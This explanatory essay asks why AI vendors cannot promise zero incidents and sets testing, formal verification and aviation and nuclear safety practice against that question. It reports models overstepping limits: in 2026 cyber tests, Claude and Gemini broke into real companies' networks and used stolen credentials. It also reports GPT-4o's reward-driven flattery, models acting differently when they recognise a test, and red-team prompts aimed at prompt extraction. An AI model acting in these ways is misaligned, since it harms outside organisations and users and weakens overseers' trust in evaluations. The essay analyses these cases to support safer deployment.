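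None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but the research on related problems was not yet part of the release process. The company had to decide whether a few experts' unease should outweigh good scores and happy users. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

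Several changes caused the problem, though each had looked beneficial when the developers tested it separately. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial with real users also relied partly on these ratings. If people tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more and score better in a trial judged by the same ratings. OpenAI doesn't explicitly make this connection, but it says the trial lacked the right signals, and the shared ratings probably explain much of that.

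The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI says it watched early usage and internal signals for two days, and that by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the model's fixed instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) gives more prominence to users' widespread complaints that ChatGPT praised almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. The two accounts are compatible. A product with fewer and less vocal users might have gone on flattering them for much longer.

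OpenAI was able to withdraw the update quickly, five days after its first release, because it runs the model on its own computers and still had the old version. But ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, so even a few days of bad advice could reach a great many people. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many conversations went wrong. It has since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch and to add tests for sycophancy, and it plans to try some updates on volunteers before a general release. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it recurs, but they will do less to catch other traits that nobody has thought to measure.

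### Other software and human habits

Testing a model alone, or with only some of its production components, can miss failures that depend on how the components work together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that developers may never have tested a safeguard with the deployed system's permissions and components.

ChatGPT's memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation to the next, is one such component. OpenAI found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. A tester who starts every conversation with an empty memory would miss those cases.

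Components can also hide each other's faults. In the Singapore pilot described earlier, the companies noticed that crashes and timeouts sometimes blocked bad answers by accident. If an engineer fixes the timeouts, the product becomes more reliable by every usual measure, but the bad answers start to reach customers. A safety test run before the repair would not have caught those answers because the timeouts were still blocking them.

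People are part of the system too, because a failure often becomes an incident only if somebody acts on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny. Suppose a tool gives one wrong answer in 1,000, and its users at first catch nine out of ten of these. One answer in 10,000 is then both wrong and unnoticed. After six months of mostly good answers, they catch only half, and the figure rises to one in 2,000. Harm becomes five times as likely, although the model has not changed. A more accurate model could make this worse, since its users would have less reason to keep checking. The human check failed in *United States v. Farris*, where a lawyer filed briefs without properly checking the citations.

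Users also find new purposes for a product. One of OpenAI's biggest lessons from the GPT-4o release was that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year before. Flattery is a nuisance in an answer about a spreadsheet but dangerous when somebody asks whether to stop taking medication, and a test plan written for last year's users may not include such questions.

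### Tests that measured something else

A system can also pass its tests and fail in production because some tests don't measure what their names suggest. On multiple-choice benchmarks, for example, a model can find the right answer by a shortcut and get a score that overstates its ability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report also warns that models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and may behave differently on them than in real use.

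*Our AI Passed Every Safety Test. We Still Had a Massive Problem* (2026) describes a much simpler fault, a mistake that the software company Tkxel made while building an assistant that takes catering orders. Its engineers wrote eight hostile prompts, some of which tried to make the assistant reveal its instructions, accept a credit card number or pose as a human. The assistant passed all eight tests.

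The engineers later noticed that the assistant begins every conversation with a fixed welcome message, "Hello! How can I help with your catering today?", and that the software doesn't call the language model until the next turn. Seven of the eight prompts had received only this message in reply. Because the message contains no credit card number, the assistant would have passed those seven tests even if the model gave in to every attack.

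The eighth prompt did reach the model, but the engineers had run it only once. Tkxel calculates that a single run has a 5% chance of revealing an attack that works one time in 20. The company now runs each attack at least three times and fails the system if any attempt succeeds. Three runs still have only a 14% chance of catching that attack. Twenty runs, which the new set-up allows, have a 64% chance, and it takes 59 to reach 95%. The company had already been running its menu recommendations three times each, with a note in the code explaining that one sample is not enough to measure a result.

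The software that compared each new version with earlier ones had another defect. It stored the safety results but did not compare them. When the engineers gave it an old version that had withstood an attack and a new one that had not, it reported no changes and approved the new version. It also treated higher scores as better, which is right for menu quality but wrong for the rate of successful attacks. Tkxel has since added 20 tests of the test software.

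Tkxel sells this kind of engineering, and no outsider has confirmed its story, but companies seldom invent embarrassing mistakes. Kaur recommends an easy remedy, which is to run the test on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Scientists call this a positive control. If Tkxel's engineers had removed the assistant's safeguards and rerun the eight prompts, the seven misdirected ones would still have passed, and the engineers would have known within minutes that the test was faulty.

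### Harm done by the tests themselves

A faulty test can cause harm as well as give misleading results. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations while being tested on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The tests were meant to run in isolated, simulated networks, but a configuration error had left some of them connected to the internet.

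Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had reached outside organisations, as SC Media reported in *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*. The six runs affected three organisations, with four runs affecting the same one. At one organisation, a model obtained login credentials and opened a database with several hundred rows of real business data. In another case, a model's code ran on 15 real systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's network.

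The earliest of these cases dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on the day its review turned up the first signs. Two of the organisations did not know about the break-ins until Anthropic told them. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a spot check of 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had a 96% chance of missing all six.

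Other developers had the same trouble with the same testing partner, an Israeli company called Irregular. Meta said its model had affected one outside organisation, and it blamed Irregular (Moon, 2026, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*). Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. Google told the Wall Street Journal that it had notified the companies, that they had suffered no harm, and that it had therefore seen no need for a public statement (Engadget, *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*). Google did not name the companies, so some may be the same ones Anthropic counted.

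Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular says a single issue was behind the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and that it told the developers in late July. The public learned of the Google cases only in September. One supplier's mistake thus affected the assessments of four competing developers, which is a drawback of having so few firms able to do this work. The July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had a different cause. OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment, whereas SC Media explains that the Claude models had received internet access by mistake.

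These events are good evidence that assessment itself carries risk, but they reveal little about how the released products behave, because Anthropic ran its tests without the safeguards that normally prevent misuse. The risk grows with the number of tests, so a developer who needs 300,000 trials of an agent with real tools has to consider what those trials could damage. Because none of the break-ins happened in production, a vendor could truthfully leave them out of its count of production incidents. The OECD's definition of an incident would include those that caused harm, since it covers the development of an AI system as well as its use.

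## Can proof or system design guarantee what testing cannot?

No number of passed tests can bring the upper bound on the failure rate to zero, but a mathematical proof can. If someone proves that a shop's software never quotes a negative price for any order of 1 to 10,000 items, that guarantee holds regardless of which order sizes are common in production or whether a hostile customer searches for one that causes an error. So some absolute promises about AI systems are sound, but they cover much less than buyers usually want.

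### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification means proving that a stated property holds for every input in a defined set. As a tiny example, take a network that receives two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and calculates

h₁ = max(0, a − b)
h₂ = max(0, b − a)
output = h₁ + h₂

We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many inputs, so a verifier works with ranges instead of single cases. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most 2, which is a weaker bound than we want, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. When a is at least as large as b, h₂ is zero and the output is h₁, which is at most 1. When b is larger, h₁ is zero and the output is h₂, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

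The computation needed for splitting grows quickly with the number of units. Each unit like h₁ can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and the verifier has to settle nearly all of them in bulk by finding tight ranges. The best tools in this year's contest for verifiers combine ranges and splitting in this way, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

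One of the contest's standard problems is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 units each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. One property to be proved is that the network never reports that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. When researchers first tried to prove such properties, the proofs took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. The 2026 contest allowed about two minutes for each. A proof of this kind covers a continuous range of distances, angles and speeds, which no flight test could do.

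For networks that classify images, researchers usually try to prove that the label stays correct when every pixel changes slightly. Ladner and colleagues report results for a network trained to make such proofs possible, which labels 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier proved that no change of up to 2/255 in any pixel, less than 1% of the brightness range, would make the label wrong. For another 6.6%, it ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. Each proof covers only one test image and slight variations of it, so the developers still need statistics to predict how often the network will label a new photograph correctly.

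One set of problems in the contest uses two vision transformers, image classifiers built on the same principle as LLMs. Each has about 70,000 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), because their designers cut the number of layers to make verification easier. The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters, while many LLMs have billions. Some of the properties to be verified for that network concern a change to a single pixel.

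Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. The winner had one such answer and an unfinished newcomer had 955. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can change the result in borderline cases. The organisers want every tool to eventually supply a proof that other software can check. Until then, a reported proof can be relied on only if the verifier has no relevant bug, though this still leaves much less doubt than a few thousand clean tests do.

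### Language models and the code they write

No comparable proof exists for a whole LLM. According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), guarantees at this scale apply to the filters around a model, a distribution of prompts, or the actions a monitor can see, rather than to the model's own worst-case behavior.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It works on models of 4 to 70 billion parameters but handles only one prompt at a time. It uses the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word to build a tree of possible replies, starting with the most likely, and runs each finished reply through an automatic checker. If passing replies account for 90% of the probability, failing replies for 2%, and unexplored replies for the remaining 8%, then the chance of a failing reply is certain to be between 2% and 10%. This chance is the elicitation probability that Jones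 and colleagues estimated by sampling, but BEAVER's bounds on it hold without any confidence level.

BEAVER is much better at proving danger than safety. A developer who tolerates a 1% failure probability can reject a prompt as soon as BEAVER has found failing replies with a total probability above 1%. To accept the prompt, she needs passing replies with a total probability of at least 99%, and a long answer has too many variants for that. If the model chooses between two equally likely words at only fifty points in its answer, there are about a million billion equally likely replies. The main results of Wadhwa and colleagues are therefore about risky prompts. BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many of these as a sampling method with the same budget.

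The bounds also depend on the checker. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so a proof that uses a toxicity classifier is a proof about what that classifier flags.

Even when a model is too large to verify, it can write programs small enough to verify. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that they met them. Proof-checking software accepted or rejected each result, so nobody had to trust the model. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. On the related task of proving programs correct in Dafny, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year, so current models probably do better in all three languages.

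Most of the tasks required a single function, such as one that adds two binary numbers. Bursuc and colleagues also found that a few of the specifications they sampled had trivial solutions. Such specifications are easy to write by accident. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list can be validly proved correct.

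### An assistant that cannot pay

A vendor can sometimes rule out a harm without reasoning about the model, by removing the model's means of causing it. For example, an assistant might read a company's invoices and draft e-mails to suppliers. The company's payment service accepts an order only with a valid credential, a secret code that identifies an authorised sender, and the assistant doesn't have one. A forged invoice may trick the model into ordering a €40,000 transfer, but the payment service will refuse it. The assistant therefore cannot make a payment, whatever its model outputs. This argument relies on no facts about the model, so it still holds after retraining and however often forged invoices arrive.

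The guarantee depends on the rest of the company's software, because the permissions in force have to match the ones in the design. If an administrator lends the assistant a colleague's account for an afternoon of debugging and forgets to take it back, the guarantee lapses without anyone noticing. Design and practice also differed in 2026, when cyber tests that were supposed to run in isolated networks reached real companies.

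The payment service has to check the credential on every route, including the old interface that one business partner still uses. The software and hardware underneath have to keep one program from reading another's secrets. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

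The assistant must also have no way of obtaining a credential. This assistant can read e-mail, so if it can also open web pages and the payment service resets forgotten passwords by e-mail, it can request a reset and follow the link, even though payments do not appear in its list of permissions.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only payments the assistant makes itself, and the company can still lose money through the assistant's other actions. For example, the assistant might copy a fraudster's bank details into a supplier's record, and a clerk might then send the fraudster the €40,000 due on the next invoice.

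The assumptions are at least easier to check than a model's behaviour. An engineer can list every account the assistant can reach, try to send one euro from each, and repeat this after every change. One refused attempt is better evidence than one harmless conversation, because the payment service applies a fixed rule, while the model's output is partly random.

If the company later wants the assistant to pay bills, it loses the absolute guarantee but can replace it with a limit on payments. The payment service could accept the assistant's orders only for approved suppliers, up to a total of €2,000 a day. Even if the assistant's failure rate is unknown, it can't pay out more than €60,000 in a thirty-day month. This works only if the payment service enforces the limit. An instruction to the model to spend no more than €2,000 is only text, and the text of a forged invoice may cause the model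 to ignore it.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such guarantees to far more capable systems. They argue that testing can't provide the confidence we expect of aircraft or nuclear plants, and they compare AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory.

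Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system stays within the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI schedules the pumps of a reservoir. In the world model, the water rises by at most half a metre an hour when the pumps are off, and the specification requires the level to stay below ten metres. With the water at eight metres, the verifier accepts a schedule that leaves the pumps off for three hours, because the level can't pass nine and a half. It rejects one that leaves them off for five. The verifier checks only the schedule, so nobody needs to understand how the AI chose it.

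Small versions of this already exist. One set of problems that Ladner and colleagues describe combines a controller with a model of what it controls, and the task is to prove that the combined system, once safe, stays safe. These systems have two to six variables, far fewer than a city's power grid.

### When the world model is wrong

A common objection is that such a proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world itself. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to build a model, and that the necessary data on starting conditions would be very hard to get. His example is the Perseverance lander, whose guarantee covered whether its onboard software would run correctly, not whether it would land on Mars.

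Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as everything in it is true. Our reservoir model, for example, gives only a maximum rate at which the water can rise, half a metre an hour, and doesn't predict the rainfall. A monitor can check whether the water rises faster than that and, if it does, hand control to a simpler backup system. Ammann adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least explicit.

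I find it hard to fault the logic of that reply, but it leaves a statistical problem. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that the verifier has approved for n steps stays safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose each step is an hour and the half-metre claim fails at most once in 10,000 hours. The guaranteed probability of staying safe is then about 90% for 1,000 hours and 42% for a year. To guarantee 99.9% for a year, the engineers would need an ε of about one in nine million. By the rule of three, showing this from records would take 3,000 years without a violation, so they would have to rely on a physical argument instead, such as the width of the pipe that feeds the reservoir.

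Critics also doubt that useful models of this kind can be built. Under Ammann's post, a commenter to whom the group had offered co-authorship called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that the proposal was less than a year old and that several funded projects would test it. The first commenter also thought run-time monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. This objection is weaker than the first, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is right, and the monitor checks whether it still is.

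### Harms that resist specification

Harmful advice is harder to define than a flooded reservoir. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Developers could substitute something measurable, such as a list of forbidden phrases, but a system optimised to satisfy the substitute may still do harm.

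Two theoretical papers argue that there are limits in principle to what can be guaranteed. Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim. It argues that, under its strict definitions, a system cannot be safe, trusted and always at least as capable as a human. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules faces fundamental as well as practical barriers. Neither argument rules out narrow guarantees, since a pocket calculator can be both safe and trusted within its small domain.

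The proponents largely accept this. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, and recommends it for power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, agrees that proofs about the inside of a large language model are unlikely to be practical. He wants to put a "gatekeeper" between the model and the world that allows an action only with a valid proof that the action meets the specification.

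Omohundro's example is a machine that makes DNA. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objected that predicting which sequences are dangerous is far beyond current biology. Omohundro replied that no such prediction is needed, because a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the gatekeeper would block all others. This works like the approved-supplier rule and has the same drawback, since the gatekeeper would also block a harmless new medicine until the board approved it.

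A proof also covers only the property in the specification. The reservoir's AI could keep the water below ten metres by draining the reservoir completely. The proof would still hold, but the town would have no water. The engineers can add a minimum level to the specification, but the proof still won't cover other concerns, such as the electricity bill, unless someone adds those too. Ammann says that the approach doesn't promise "100% safety" and should work alongside other methods.

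### Guarantees about an average

Conformal methods offer a weaker guarantee that suits language models better. Suppose an assistant gives each claim in its answer a confidence score, and a filter deletes the claims with low scores. For each of 999 past questions with known answers, the developers find the least strict filter setting that would have deleted every false claim. They rank these settings from most lenient to strictest and set the filter to the 950th.

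If the next question comes from the same source as the old ones, its required level is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the filtered answer has at least a 95% chance of containing no false claims. This guarantee requires no assumptions about how the model works. It holds even if the scores are poor, although the filter will then delete many true claims too.

The 95% is an average over all questions, so the guarantee can still hold if 4% of them are about tax and the filter fails on every one of those. Like the bounds from ordinary tests, the guarantee no longer applies once customers start to ask different questions. The guaranteed error rate also can't reach zero. With 999 past questions whose answers are known, the lowest error rate the developers can guarantee is one in 1,000. To guarantee one in 100,000, they would need 99,999 such questions.

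### Which absolute claims are defensible?

A vendor can defend a promise that an event will never happen if software can recognise that event exactly, such as a payment or a deleted record, and if every route to it passes through a component that has been checked. The vendor must also keep the configuration unchanged after the check. "The assistant cannot send money from this account" and "the assistant cannot spend more than €2,000 a day" can both meet these conditions.

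A claim about a network's own outputs can also be absolute if the network is small enough to verify and the claim specifies the property and the range of inputs. The same is true of a claim about a verified program, whether a person or an AI wrote it, as long as a person has read the specification and agrees that it describes what the customer needs.

"The assistant will never give harmful advice" meets none of these conditions, and neither does "zero incidents" for a product whose main output is text that people act on. The job candidate who didn't apply because she read in a model's output that she lacked a licence was harmed by the text itself. The feature could still produce that text if SEEK removed its access to every payment system and database the company owns.

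## How do aviation, nuclear power and industrial control accept the risk that remains?

A vendor can rule out a few exactly defined events by design, but some risk remains in any product whose output people act on. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants have for decades approved machines that could kill people, without requiring a promise of zero accidents. The manufacturer or operator must show that its design keeps each kind of accident rare enough for its severity, or that reducing the risk further would cost far too much.

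### One in a billion per flight hour

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in Europe. Both set the permitted probability of a failure according to the harm it would do. The limits below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers that uses the same terms as EASA's guide.

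| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, death or serious injury for a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

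The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems. They therefore allowed one such accident in ten million hours. Analysing every hazard together was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion hours.

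The limit thus applies to each kind of failure separately, and the total risk depends on a guess that there are a hundred kinds. The FAA has kept the limit because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It says the limit is not a target for the accident rate, and that a calculated probability below one in a billion doesn't help if experience shows that the failure can happen.

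No manufacturer can test for a billion hours, as Butler and Finelli showed, so engineers calculate the failure rate from parts they can measure. In one FAA example, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a backup has already failed unnoticed, and the main component fails once in a million hours. If the two failures are independent, both occur together once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, about three million failure-free hours would support the main component's rate, whereas testing the combination directly would take three billion.

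Besides this arithmetic, the FAA requires designers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to ensure that no such failure is catastrophic. A long clean record doesn't exempt a manufacturer from this rule. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) says that experience without a particular failure may be extensive, "but it can never be enough".

### Software without a failure rate

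Valves corrode and sensors wear out, so engineers can estimate how often they fail. A programming error, by contrast, is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. In 1988 the FAA said it was not feasible to assess the number or kind of errors that remain in finished software.

Aviation regulators therefore judge how a company developed the software. They accept the DO-178C standard, which sorts software into levels by the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on an aircraft, as Holloway and Graydon (2018) explain in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA report for the FAA. Level A covers software that could contribute to a catastrophe and has 71 objectives. Level D, for minor effects, has 26, and Level E has none.

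Developers at Level A have to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and back again. They also have to show that their tests exercise the logic thoroughly. For example, if the software sounds a warning when the wheels are up and the aircraft is low, the tests must show that changing either condition alone can change the result.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes DO-178C's warning that a software level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". In reply to a comment on its rules, EASA explained that for development errors it translates "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process. Regulators thus accept Level A for software in a system with a one-in-a-billion target, but nobody has shown that meeting Level A's 71 objectives achieves that figure. The best evidence for the practice is the record of aircraft already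 in service.

Holloway and Graydon also point out that DO-178C relies on a separate safety analysis and on the requirements given to the programmers. If either is wrong, the software can meet every objective and still do something dangerous.

### The wrong assumption on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle to the oncoming air. Faulty data from one sensor could activate it. Boeing's engineers classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because they assumed the pilots would recognise the problem and switch off the motor moving the tail.

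The classification determined how often the failure was allowed to occur. If 400 aircraft each fly ten hours a day, the limit for a major failure allows about 15 a year, while the limit for a catastrophic one allows about one every 685 years. The rule against single failures applies only when the result would be catastrophic, so Boeing could rely on one sensor because the failure was classified as "major".

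In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. According to Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2019), investigators linked both crashes to MCAS, which had acted on faulty data from a single sensor and repeatedly forced the nose down. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined the assumptions about pilots. The board's chairman said the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed they would, and had faced multiple simultaneous alarms and alerts. According to Aerospace America, Boeing had not tested pilots' reactions to that full set of alerts.

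The analysis had put the failure in the wrong class, so a better estimate of the sensor's failure rate would not have revealed the mistake. According to Reuters, an international panel also found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. The FAA (2021) later listed the single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second. Boeing's revised design compares two sensors and limits how often MCAS can act.

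The FAA had also authorised Boeing employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf, and the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* examined the conflicts of interest in that arrangement.

Since the crashes, Congress has told the FAA to emphasise that manufacturers should document how long pilots take to respond to failures. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability that a pilot will make an error. If specialists judge that a crew will notice the warning and have time to act, the analysis assumes the crew will respond correctly. An AI vendor makes a similar assumption when it counts on a customer to read every answer critically.

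### As low as reasonably practicable

British nuclear regulation also has numerical limits, but meeting them is not enough, because the law requires operators to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Inspectors more often say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* treats the two phrases as interchangeable.

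The test comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so a precaution that costs slightly more than the benefit is worth is still required.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated nuclear safety, first published tolerability limits for nuclear power stations in 1988, at the request of the inspector who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. HSE put the highest tolerable risk of death at about one in 1,000 a year for a worker and one in 10,000 for a member of the public. Above those limits, an operator normally can't justify a risk by the cost of reducing it. Below about one in a million a year, HSE regarded the risk as broadly acceptable and would not usually ask for further reductions. Between these levels,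 the operator has to show that its risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

Suppose a modification costs £200,000 and would prevent an average of 0.04 deaths over the plant's remaining life. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £80,000, and the cost is 2.5 times as high. HSE told the Sizewell B inquiry that an operator should spend up to about twice the benefit where the public's risk is low and up to ten times where it is high. This operator would have to make the modification if the risk to neighbours was close to the upper limit, but probably not if it was close to one in a million.

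The operator of a nuclear plant writes the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the plant is safe enough for its stated use. Inspectors from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can reject it and withhold permission to operate. In the safety case, the operator has to justify the precautions it left out as well as those it took, which a failure rate alone doesn't do.

### Sizewell B

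Sizewell B began producing power in 1995 and was the first British reactor to use software in its primary protection system, which shuts the reactor down when temperatures, pressures or other readings leave their safe range. The system has four channels, so a broken circuit in one doesn't stop the others. But all four run the same software, and an error in it could disable them together.

The owner, Nuclear Electric, originally wanted the software-based system to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times the reactor needed it to act. It eventually claimed a limit of one failure in 1,000. It could accept this weaker claim because the station also has a secondary protection system, built from simple magnetic circuits that contain no software.

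Even one in 1,000 required a lot of evidence. The regulator wanted proof of good development work and separate checks by people outside the development team. These people analysed the source code mathematically, compared it with the compiled program, and tested the finished system on simulated reactor faults. ONR still asks for this kind of "multi-legged" demonstration because it considers computer-based systems too complex for traditional reliability assessment.

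The modest claim also made the target practical to test. About 3,000 realistic demands without a failure support a failure rate below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, and a simulator can generate that many. Real operation produces too few. If a reactor needed an emergency shutdown once a year, thirty years without a failure would show only that the protection system fails less than about one time in ten.

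Nuclear Electric thus claimed less for the component that was hardest to assess and relied on a simpler one for the rest. Adding copies of the same software would not have achieved this. An AI vendor could similarly make a limited claim about its model and rely on, say, a fixed payment limit to prevent the worst losses.

### Safety integrity levels

Refineries, chemical plants and many factories use the IEC 61508 standard for their electronic safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), which set how reliably a safety function must work. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reproduces the levels, along with an annex on how much failure-free use would justify relying on existing software.

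| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands without a failure, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 |

These counts follow the rule of three and are enough for the strictest rate in each band. For functions that work continuously, the standard sets limits per hour, and SIL 4 would need three billion hours without a dangerous failure. The annex is optional, and the standard also prescribes development methods that become stricter at higher levels.

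Daniels and Tudor prefer aviation's refusal to give software a failure rate. They describe a program that works 65,535 times and then fails because a counter overflows. After those successes, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about one in 22,000, but the next run is certain to fail. The rule assumes every run has the same chance of failure, which is false for a program that changes with use. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have the same problem.

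The plant's owner decides which level it needs. Suppose a fault in the controls makes the pressure in a vessel rise dangerously once every ten years, and the owner will accept a burst once in a million years. An alarm alerts an operator, who fails to stop the rise one time in ten. A relief valve fails one time in 100. If these layers are independent, the vessel would burst once in 10,000 years:

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 per year

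The owner therefore adds an automatic shutdown that fails at most once in 100 times, which requires SIL 2. The expected rate is then one burst in a million years, although no layer is better than 99% reliable. Regulators may inspect the analysis, and outside assessors can certify the equipment.

The 61508 Association's *Legacy Systems* (2009) reported a general lack of awareness at plants of the role safety systems play and whether they achieve adequate safety.

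### When the layers share a cause

The multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the automatic shutdown in this plant read the same pressure sensor, which is stuck one time in 200. Each device can still meet its own target, because the sensor accounts for only some of its failures. But the two now fail together about once in 180 demands instead of once in 1,000, and the vessel bursts about five and a half times as often as the owner calculated.

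The risk is much higher if the control system also uses that sensor. A stuck reading can then make the pressure rise and disable both devices that should respond, leaving only the relief valve to protect the vessel. If half of the dangerous pressure rises start this way, the vessel bursts about once in 2,000 years, which is 500 times as often as the owner's limit allows.

Something similar happened at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, in December 2005. A gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank. The alarms that depended on the gauge did not sound because the level appeared constant. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it was not working. The tank overflowed, and the resulting explosion injured more than 40 people.

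Engineers allow for shared causes by estimating what fraction of failures will disable several channels together. If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million demands. If just 5% of each channel's failures also disable the other, the rate rises to about one in 20,000. Adding a third channel exposed to the same causes hardly reduces that rate. British nuclear inspectors therefore do not generally accept claims better than one failure in 100,000 demands where a common cause could defeat all the channels, and they may expect a higher claimed failure rate for complex or novel equipment.

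Identical copies of a program share all their errors, and separate versions written by different teams can still fail together. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write software to the same specification. Most versions were very reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Hatton later calculated from those data that a majority vote among three versions would reduce failures by a factor of five to nine on average, a useful gain but much smaller than independent versions would provide. The FAA and EASA have disagreed about how much weight to give such dissimilar software.

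### What carries over to AI

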